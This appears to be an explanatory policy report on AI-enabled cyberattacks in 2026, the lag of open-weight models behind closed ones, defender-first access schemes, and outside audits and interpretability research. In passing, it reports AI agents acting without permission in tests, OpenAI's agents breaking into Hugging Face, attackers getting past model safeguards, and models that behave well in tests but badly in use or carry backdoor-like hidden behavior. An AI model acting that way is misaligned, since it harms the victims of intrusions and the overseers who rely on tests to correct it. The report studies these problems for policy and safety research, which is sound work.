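| PHP2Shell | At least six, plus 24 firewalls in Dream's report | Helped find the flaws; the firewall attacker also used it |
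| GitLab flaw fixed October 12 | An attempt on Alpine Linux, outcome unknown | None reported |
| GitLab flaw fixed October 21 | None reported | None reported |
| ConnectWise | Many organizations | Attackers used ARTEX |
| Ports and shipping companies | More than 40 listed victims | None reported |
| Onamae, a Japanese server provider | More than 26,700 servers | None reported |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Up to $5.5 billion stolen, by early reports | None reported |

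Of the month's cases, only the ConnectWise and firewall campaigns had both confirmed break-ins and evidence that the attackers used AI. Attackers in the other cases may have used it without leaving a trace.

The date of a news story is also a misleading guide to when an attack happened. Two stories came out in late October, but hackers had access to the database service TiDB Cloud from September 9 to October 7, and in August an activist group took the data on US Homeland Security employees that it later leaked. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) also includes cases in which AI agents acted without permission during tests or research, which are a different problem from criminals using AI.

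Total losses are hard to interpret because one theft could be larger than a year's change in ordinary ransomware payments. According to early reports, the attacker in the Binance theft gained control of at least $1.2 billion, which equals more than 3,700 ransoms at GuidePoint's average.

*Belarusian state hackers get on the data-wiping train* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security company ESET had "not noticed AI substantially reshaping" state-linked hacking over the previous six months. That period ran from April through September, so it ended about when the ConnectWise campaign began.

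*The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) gives a more speculative reason to think AI attacks are still of limited use. Iran and Russia both physically attacked data centers during their wars, although a cyberattack would probably have been cheaper and more precise. This is weak evidence, because Iran's drone strikes came in March, before Mythos Preview, and physical damage can last longer. Amazon still could not restore some of the data it lost.

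### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

A few weeks before the PHP2Shell disclosure, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. Lambert considered GLM 5.3 about as capable as Mythos Preview at the tasks that had caused alarm, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM 5.3's release.

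Lambert was answering warnings from April, later collected in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted that attackers with Mythos would have exploits for nearly all software and that "it would be chaos".

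On October 30, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. Lambert no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. Lambert also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use GLM 5.3's Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

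By early December, events fit Lambert's forecast better than the most dramatic warnings. Attackers had used AI in serious campaigns, and emergency repairs had disrupted many organizations, but there was no sign of general chaos. Mowshowitz was partly right about how many flaws could be found, since defenders with Mythos found thousands. Anthropic's warning was too vague to judge because it included no date or measure of severity.

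GLM 5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, though, because it came out roughly four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. During that time, Mozilla, Cloudflare and others used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Attackers with a leaked copy of Mythos in April would have faced software with more of those flaws. Wiblin was warning about that situation, which never occurred, so the calm after August can't refute the warning.

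GLM 5.3 had also been available for only three to four months, so most criminals may not have learned to use it well yet. A clearer forecast would name an event and a deadline. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, within a year of the release, an attack relying on an open-weight model would cause at least $4 billion in damage, as much as the WannaCry worm did. They would still have to agree on what counts as relying on such a model.

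### Why the totals cannot give the net effect

The net effect of broad access depends partly on what would have happened under narrower access, which the statistics don't show. For example, annual losses might rise from $100 million to $130 million after a model's release. If they would have reached $120 million under narrower access, broad access added $10 million in losses. If they would have reached $150 million, it prevented $20 million.

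Better detection can also increase reported attacks even when actual attacks haven't increased. If attackers break into 1,000 firms every year and AI monitoring raises the share that notice from 40 to 60 percent, reported break-ins rise by half. Nobody reports the attacks that a patch prevents. A volunteer who fixes a flaw in an image library may save 5,000 firms from a break-in, but the only record is another published vulnerability.

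Harm can also take a long time to appear. The attacker in Dream's report left a way back into 22 firewalls and may not have used it yet. A patch from 2026 may likewise prevent attacks for years, so a comparison over a few months could miss much of both the harm and the protection.

The Lojack study avoided many of these problems by comparing cities with and without the tracker. Researchers can't make that comparison for open-weight models, because people almost anywhere could download GLM 5.3 once Z.ai published it. During those months, commercial models also improved, police arrested gang members, and wars gave governments new reasons to attack, so even a perfect count of attacks couldn't separate the effects of all these causes.

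### Comparisons that would tell more

Researchers could compare products that defenders have scanned with AI to similar unscanned ones. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because defenders scan important software first and attackers also prefer to target it. Anthropic can't scan every open-source project at once, so it could choose the order by lottery among projects of similar size and importance. Researchers could then use the projects still waiting to estimate what happens without a scan.

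Attackers may move from scanned products to unscanned ones, as some car thieves did in Mexico. Imagine two groups of products that each suffer 40 attacks a year. After defenders scan one group, it has 50 attacks and the other has 70, which suggests that scanning prevented 20. But if five of the 70 attacks moved over from the scanned group, each group would have had 65 attacks without scanning, and scanning prevented only 10 overall. Researchers could estimate this shift by comparing attacks on unscanned products that could easily replace scanned ones as targets with attacks on those that couldn't.

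Such a study would have to be large, because attackers exploit few flaws. If scanning cut the share of projects with an exploited flaw from 2 to 1 percent a year, researchers would need about 2,300 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects by November. In a smaller study, researchers could search both groups again with a different model and count the serious flaws that remain. This would show whether scanning makes the code safer, but not how many attacks it prevents.

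Even a successful scanning study would measure only the value of searching with AI. To measure the value of broad access, researchers also need to know who found each flaw. If a volunteer with a public model found one, researchers could ask whether a selected defender would have found it too, and how much later. Published cases in which several teams independently found the same flaw would help with this estimate.

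Investigators could record which models they find evidence of in a fixed sample of break-ins. This is sometimes possible, as Dream showed when it found Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi. A consistent record would help separate harm done with open-weight models from harm done with public services, although attackers who run a model on their own machines will often leave no evidence of it. Insurers could publish the number of incidents per 1,000 customers for the same group of firms each year, so that growth in their business would not be mistaken for growth in crime.

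### What two expert assessments conclude

Without such comparisons, experts have to reason mostly from how attack and defense work. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect AI to favor attackers in the near term. According to their report *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI can easily compress attackers' work, such as finding flaws and writing deceptive messages, into fewer steps. AI does less to speed up defenders' work, which requires checking alerts, coordinating several teams and not breaking the systems they protect.

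The National Academies think the advantage could later move to defenders. An organization can see far more of its own network than an intruder can, and AI could use that information to look for flaws, repair them and watch for attacks continuously. But this would take sustained investment and better incentives.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The two assessments are compatible, because the National Academies call a near-term advantage for attackers only likely and leave the longer term open. The National Academies also acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs at attack or defense.

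Evidence from late 2026 modestly supports the National Academies' near-term view. Beazley's figures show more attacks through exposed services, and in the ConnectWise and firewall campaigns, capable groups used AI while many organizations were still slow to patch. But the low number of confirmed PHP2Shell break-ins is evidence against a very large advantage for attackers, at least with flaws that are hard to exploit reliably.

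Neither assessment settles whether broad access is better than narrower access, since AI could favor attackers under either. The National Academies think controlling access to the strongest models may give defenders more time. They do not expect such controls to last, because other developers, including some abroad, will release capable open-weight models.

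## Would giving defenders access first do better than giving it to everyone?

Defender-first access aims to give defenders time before a capability spreads. A developer lets selected defenders use a model before it, or an equally capable model from another developer, becomes widely available. The head start runs from defenders' first use of a capability until attackers get access to an equal one. Its value depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders repair in that time.

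### Why there is a head start to give

Pilz, Heim and Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why new capabilities usually reach a few developers first. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper over time to train a model of a given quality, so more developers can afford to do it (the "access effect"). But the same savings let the developers with the biggest budgets train even better models (the "performance effect"). These leading developers therefore see a dangerous capability before it spreads, and can warn others and help them prepare.

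*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that developers adopt "differential access" with three levels. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even at the strictest level, some defenders would get access so that they could prepare for attackers with similar tools.

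Anthropic followed this logic when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on April 7, 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Its researchers later explained the reasoning in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They expected many other models to gain the same ability to build exploits, and wanted trusted defenders to find flaws before that happened.

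OpenAI, which runs the Daybreak program for defenders, relies more on offering different versions of a model. The public could use GPT-5.5 with safeguards, while GPT-5.5-Cyber was for security work. In June, OpenAI made the cyber version more capable and less likely to refuse, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Both companies require organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Unregistered defenders and attackers can both do more under OpenAI's arrangement than they could under Glasswing, because they can use the public version for whatever it doesn't refuse.

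### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer that holds back its own model can't stop competitors from catching up. Several groups have therefore estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking.

The UK's AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require a decade of security experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model to a closed one with a similar average success rate and counts the months between their releases. Z.ai's GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

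GLM 5.2 was further behind in longer attacks. One of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM 5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. From the two results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

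The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, combines several tests into one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, much as exam boards do to compare students who took different exams. Each 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 percent of the time. GLM 5.2 scored similarly to Opus 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which agrees with AISI's lower figure.

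Epoch AI also combines tests into an index. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM 5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and estimate a lag of six to seven months. They count back from October, when they published the estimate, but Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 in mid-August. Counting from one release to the next, as AISI does, gives a lag of roughly four to six months, which is closer to AISI's estimate.

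| Estimate | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM 5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM 5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM 5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April) | 6–7 months, counted back from October |
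| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | about 5 months |

The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which concludes that the lag has broadly held since July. Lyptus Research estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus measured hacking tasks by how long they take humans, and found that the length of the tasks models could complete had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

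An average lag is a poor forecast for any particular capability. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. One measure of what happened next is ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patches, and scores how powerful an exploit it can build from each. CAISI measured 21 percent for GLM 5.2 and later 32 percent for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. In August, Z.ai reported 54 percent for GLM 5.3.

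According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai achieved this just by training GLM 5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, rather than training a new model from scratch. A shortage of advanced chips, which some observers expect to keep Chinese developers behind, may do so for the largest training runs, but it evidently didn't prevent a model from more than doubling its exploit score in about two months. A company planning on a six-month head start should therefore be ready for a much shorter one.

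### From April 7 to the end of August

Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on August 14 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after more safety tests. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even this open-weight developer gave some defenders a very short head start. The weights came out around the end of August, a little less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

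Fasano and colleagues treat GLM 5.3's release as the end of the head start, because they found that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help and that its safeguards were easy to get around. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying its rival's release as reckless. But by making this comparison, Anthropic also admits that a rival caught up quickly, and other evidence mostly supports the comparison. CAISI judged GLM 5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai reported a score of 54 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai's score for GLM 5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's. Epoch AI's index puts GLM 5.3 five points below Mythos Preview.

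By September, when anyone could download a model of similar ability, Anthropic knew of patches for 421 of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers (the November total of 629, minus the 208 added since). If Anthropic sent reports at a steady rate, it had sent about 3,700 by the end of August, and roughly one in nine had led to a known patch.

That share is low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old. But even if all 421 patches had been for reports sent by May 22, maintainers would have resolved only 26 percent of those reports, or 35 percent if a quarter were duplicates. So most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were probably still unpatched when the head start ended.

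Companies that searched their own code made better use of the time, but even Mozilla missed the unpublished flaw that GLM 5.3 later used to get past Firefox's protections. The flaw may have been in new code, or perhaps nobody had used Mythos Preview to look in the right place.

The head start may also have been shorter than five months for some attackers. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 from April, and attackers who could get past its safeguards had much of Mythos Preview's ability. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 slightly above GLM 5.3. With its outer safeguards switched off, GPT-5.5 solved more of CAISI's hacking puzzles than Mythos Preview did (70.5 against 65.6 percent), though it did worse on ExploitBench (41 against 57 percent).

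Attackers who use old flaws didn't need to wait for access. In April, Chmura expected more attacks on known but unpatched vulnerabilities over the next few months. Giving selected firms a better tool for finding new flaws does little to protect a hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches.

### How many extra fixes would broad access need?

Immediate release gives attackers the model sooner, but it also lets more people look for flaws. A small calculation shows how many more fixes the extra people would have to produce to offset the attackers' earlier access.

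Suppose there are 1,000 serious flaws and two periods of five months each. With defender-first access, selected defenders use the new model to fix 300 flaws at a steady rate during the first period, so an average of 850 are open. Attackers have only older tools and exploit 1 percent of that average, or 8.5 flaws. In the second period, attackers also have the new model and exploit 10 percent of the remaining 700, or 70 flaws. The total is 78.5 exploited flaws.

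With immediate release, attackers exploit 10 percent in both periods. Suppose so many more people are searching that defenders fix 500 flaws in the first period. Attackers then exploit 75 flaws in that period and 50 in the next, for a total of 125, so defender-first access does better despite producing fewer fixes. Immediate release would need 810 fixes in the first period to match it, 2.7 times as many as the selected defenders made.

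The answer changes if attackers' older tools are almost as good:

| Share of open flaws exploited with older tools | Flaws exploited with defenders first | Fixes that immediate release needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.5 | 810 |
| 5% | 112.5 | 583 |
| 10% | 155 | 300 |

In the bottom row, holding the model back takes nothing away from attackers, so even one extra fix makes immediate release better. A developer that is far ahead should therefore put more weight on a head start for defenders than one whose rivals offer nearly the same model to the public. The calculation leaves out fixes made in the second period. Including them would favor defender-first access, because it leaves more flaws for the newcomers to fix.

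Wider access seems unlikely to produce two or three times as many fixes for shared open-source code within five months. Maintainers already had thousands of reports that they had not turned into patches, and more searchers would mostly lengthen the queue. Private code is different because only its owner can search it, and the owner can usually repair it too. Anthropic's business customers, for example, repaired their own code quickly with the generally available Opus 4.7. Limiting that model to fifty selected organizations would have prevented many of those repairs.

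The case for giving defenders access first is strongest for shared code, where the externality is largest, because a few well-equipped teams can search it for vulnerabilities on everyone's behalf. But the argument holds only if somebody then writes the patches.

### Who gets left out

A program that gives selected defenders access first may miss a programmer who maintains patient-records software for sixty clinics in one small country. Nobody at a large American company is likely to examine that software. Even a fair selection committee can't easily find such programmers, and a small firm may not have time to apply.

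Z.ai makes defense part of its case for open weights, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield," according to Axios. Along with GLM 5.3, it announced a program that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache software.

These figures are weaker support for open weights than they appear. They are Z.ai's own counts of the flaws its models found, and they don't show how many were patched. An AI company can also scan public code for maintainers without releasing its model's weights, as Anthropic does. Open weights are most useful to people whose code the AI company can't see or wouldn't bother to scan.

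Price also matters to defenders. At the developers' own prices, one run through AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An IT contractor who wanted to run a test of that size for each of forty dental practices would pay about $3,400 with Opus and $48 with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek test would miss more, because that model didn't get as far into the network. Attackers also save money by using cheaper models, and they need to find only one practice with a serious weakness.

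The best-documented case of a defender needing an open-weight model is that of Hugging Face, a company with plenty of expertise that runs a platform for sharing AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When it investigated, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. It used GLM 5.2 instead, according to Axios. A victim investigating a break-in has to handle stolen passwords and malicious code, so its requests can look like an attacker's.

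Supporters of managed access can reply that a developer should have verified Hugging Face in advance. Verification does seem to help, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more attack puzzles after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. But most organizations don't know beforehand that they will need a model to respond to an attack, and approval comes too late if it takes five days and an intruder needs ten hours. Developers could reduce the problem by verifying incident-response firms, which victims already call in emergencies, though Hugging Face would still have had to find such a firm and give it the company's data.

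Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects more broadly that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions permanently, but a weaker one against giving defenders a head start. Supporters of a head start also expect the capability to spread, and they need attackers to be delayed only long enough for defenders to fix something important.

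But delay harms defenders who are left out, even when it works. If the clinics' programmer could have used Mythos Preview in April but instead got GLM 5.3 at the end of August, an attacker who knew about a flaw in the patient-records software would have had almost five more months to exploit it. Large firms avoid this harm because they are in the access program. A developer that counts only what its partners find will therefore overestimate how well the restriction is working.

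Lambert is closer to the view that open models balance attack and defense. That seems right for a firm that has no chance of getting into a restricted program, provided it has somebody who can use the models. This condition matters because small firms have been slow to adopt AI. An open model protects the sixty clinics only if their programmer runs it before an attacker does.

### Nineteen days without two models

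Defenders can lose access to a model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 48 hours, citing a narrow security concern. According to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5*, Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* mentions a full suspension only for Fable 5. Both models were available again on July 1.

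A good measure of the damage would compare how many flaws defenders found and fixed before, during and after those 19 days, but no such comparison seems to exist. Anthropic's published totals for open-source software are from May 22 and August 26, so they wouldn't show a dip in June. A rise in attacks during those weeks would also be weak evidence of the damage, because attackers may take months to use a flaw that defenders failed to fix.

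The immediate loss was probably small. Mythos 5 had come out that month, so few defenders could have built their work around it by June 12. The order did not name older Anthropic models such as Opus 4.7. On June 23, during the withdrawal, Axios reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos-class models, which often cost more and were harder to get. OpenAI had also just improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, which outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks.

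A pause in searching also does little harm while repairs lag behind discoveries. At about three known patches a day, maintainers would finish about 60 in 19 days, and Anthropic's unpatched reports from May were already enough to keep them busy for more than a year.

None of this applies to a defender who was using one of the two models during an intrusion. A security team that loses its main tool halfway through an investigation may need several days to set up another, and even a short delay can determine whether the intruder steals the data. No public account from those weeks describes such a case, but victims seldom publish such details.

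Foreign defenders had more reason to worry about losing access, since a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Poland could meet every condition an American developer sets and still be cut off because of its location. On June 16, four days after the order, Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which anyone could download and keep. It was much weaker than Anthropic's best models, scoring 21 percent on ExploitBench against 57 percent for Mythos Preview. But once a hospital had the model on its own machines, no government could remove it by sending an order to Z.ai. AISI counts this permanence as both a benefit and a risk of open weights.

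The episode shows that a restricted program needs a substitute model ready, because a firm that can switch within a day loses much less than one that has tied its monitoring to a single supplier. It doesn't test defender-first access, since the order took the models from both defenders and attackers.

### Using the months better

The value of a longer head start depends on how fast defenders fix what they find. In the table below, defenders find all the flaws on the first day and then fix the same proportion of the remaining ones each month. If half are fixed after h months, the share fixed after a head start of T months is 1 − 2^(−T/h):

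| Time to fix half the flaws | Two-week head start | Four months | Seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| 6 months | 5% | 37% | 55% |
| 2 years | 1% | 11% | 18% |

Z.ai's two-week delay would have made little difference except to the very fastest defenders. Extending a head start from four months to seven matters most in the middle row, because defenders in the top row have nearly finished by four months and those in the bottom row are too slow for three more months to change much.

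Faster repair can do more than a longer delay. Defenders in the bottom row take two years to fix half the flaws, so they would fix 11 percent in a four-month head start. Three extra months would raise that share to 18 percent. Cutting the time to fix half the flaws to six months would instead raise it to 37 percent, without extending the delay.

Repairing the flaws might not be expensive. If a skilled programmer can fix an average flaw in one day for $1,000, fixing those in the 4,458 reports that had no known patch in November would cost about $4.5 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because some flaws take weeks to fix and programmers need time to learn an old program well, however much they are paid. On the other hand, many of the reports may need no fix. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free model use to search for flaws under Project Glasswing, and the repairs would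 cost less than a quarter of that even at five times the estimate.

Developers could also admit the people who look after many small organizations, such as IT contractors, hospital associations and national incident-response teams. Admitting 500 contractors with forty clients each would cover 20,000 organizations and take ten times as many approvals as Glasswing's fifty. But each added account is another that a criminal can steal, and a contractor already has access to its clients' networks. Developers would have to watch these accounts closely, and could give them a version of the model that only tests networks whose owners have registered them.

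A restriction should also end once attackers can download an equally capable model, because keeping the original from ordinary defenders then no longer denies attackers that capability. This was roughly the situation with Mythos Preview by the end of August. The case for a head start then applied to the stronger closed models that followed it. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 171 on Epoch AI's index, eleven points above GLM 5.3.

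## What do outside safety researchers and auditors gain from broad access?

AI models have flaws of their own. A model may give a criminal instructions it should withhold, repeat private data from its training, or behave well in tests but badly in use. An outsider who finds such a flaw and persuades the developer to fix it protects all the model's users, much as the volunteer's patch protected every firm that used the image library. But how much outsiders can find depends on what the developer lets them do with the model, and a public service allows much less than downloaded weights.

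### From questions and answers to training data

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels of access:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any input | Run test questions, write attacks by hand, try attacks that worked on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use those probabilities to guide attacks |
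| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model without copying it | Study activations, calculate attacks, fine-tune the model |
| White-box | The weights | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Trace a problem to a decision made in development |

A public AI service gives researchers mostly black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. Open weights give everyone white-box access, so researchers can also study a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). But open weights often come without the training data, so researchers may be able to see what a model does internally without being able to trace it to the data.

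Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a serious audit, mainly because the auditor has to guess which inputs cause trouble. Suppose someone trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion such phrases, so an auditor who tries a million has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. An auditor with the weights can narrow the search by calculating which small changes to an input move the model closer to a bad answer. Fine-tuning can also bring out harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally show.

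Black-box tests can mislead too. If a public service refuses a request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if the developer later publishes the weights, because the filter won't come with them. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access, which is safer for the developer than deeper access and shows how the system will behave for its users. But the paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears.

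Researchers have asked for more access to models for years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing a 2023 study by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager among others, says that developers' public interfaces lack the depth and flexibility that much research requires. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what outside researchers need, including fine-tuning, internal activations and the "base model", which is the model before a developer trains it to act as an assistant. They also need old versions, which developers often withdraw. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, so another researcher can repeat an experiment on it years later.

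*After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access, includes the programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for outside researchers. Some programs offer credits, which make it cheaper to query a company's models but don't by themselves let anyone look inside them. Evaluators can also have limited time with a model, whereas someone who has downloaded its weights can study it without a deadline. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats evaluators' time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it.

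### Does unlearning remove dangerous knowledge?

Some research would have been impossible without the weights. For example, to make an open-weight model safe to release, a developer might first try to remove its knowledge of hacking, a process called unlearning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity topics. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

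The unlearning methods that worked on the widest range of questions seemed to act like a backdoor, in which something in the input switches the model to different behavior. Someone who tested these models only by asking questions would have seen their scores fall and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. A developer that relied on the same test could release a model whose dangerous knowledge an attacker might recover. If this finding stops even one such release, it protects people who have no connection to the research.

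Shone and Dunlap also looked for hidden behavior in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find the trained behavior. This could help a company that wants to use a stranger's altered version of an open model, and one person's audit would protect everybody else who downloads that version. The method needs the weights of both models. It may also work less well against someone trying to defeat it, since the researchers who trained these models wanted a defect they could study.

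### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

The most discussed finding of late 2026 that required access to model weights is also the hardest to evaluate. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. A neuron is one of a network's basic units, and it produces a positive or negative number for each piece of text. Researchers had come to believe that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so they trained a second model to separate those concepts.

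Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90 percent of these sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The gap is very large, although the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

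Part of the explanation is that a neuron that seems to mix concepts has often just extended a single concept. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an older image model, a famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share.

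If this is right, auditors could watch particular neurons for signs of trouble. Shone and Dunlap tried this with harmful text and found that neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure can be compatible with Cammarata's, because a researcher can know what single neurons do without knowing what they do together. If a researcher has a 90 percent chance of understanding each neuron and a step of reasoning depends on 20 of them, the chance of understanding all 20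 is about 12 percent.

Because anyone could download such models, outsiders could check the work within weeks. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for any given piece of text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that the numbers came from a single model, and tested 23 open models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each prediction therefore takes more work to explain as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to interpret.

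Nobody outside the leading labs knows whether their closed models look the same. Cammarata found similar results in open models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the work should carry over to closed models, but regrets that outsiders can't check. Shone and Dunlap, who did their research in a fellowship program at Anthropic, also reported results for open-weight models.

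It would help to know what share of published safety research depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues wrote that most academic work on evaluating AI had historically used models with open parameters, data and methods, but they gave no figure. Even an accurate count of studies that use open models would overstate the dependence somewhat, because some researchers choose those models only for convenience and could have done the same work through a publicly available service.

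### Reporting a flaw in a model

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone can act on it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) say many researchers don't report the flaws they find in AI systems, or report them to only one developer when several have the same problem. *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper they summarize, proposes copying much of the existing system for reporting software flaws.

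Fear of legal trouble is one reason researchers don't report flaws they find. A developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and read strictly, these terms cover a lot of ordinary testing. Suppose a researcher hopes for a $500 bounty but sees a 1 percent chance of a dispute that would cost $100,000. The expected cost is $1,000, so the researcher keeps quiet. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published rules for testing. Such a promise would not necessarily stop a developer from closing the researcher's account, which could also end the project. Researchers who have downloaded a model's weights don't need an account to keep testing it.

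The proposal also includes a standard report form, which asks for the system and time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the researcher should also say how often they occur. This matters more for AI than for most software because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who sends it 20 times will miss the flaw 98 percent of the time, while an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

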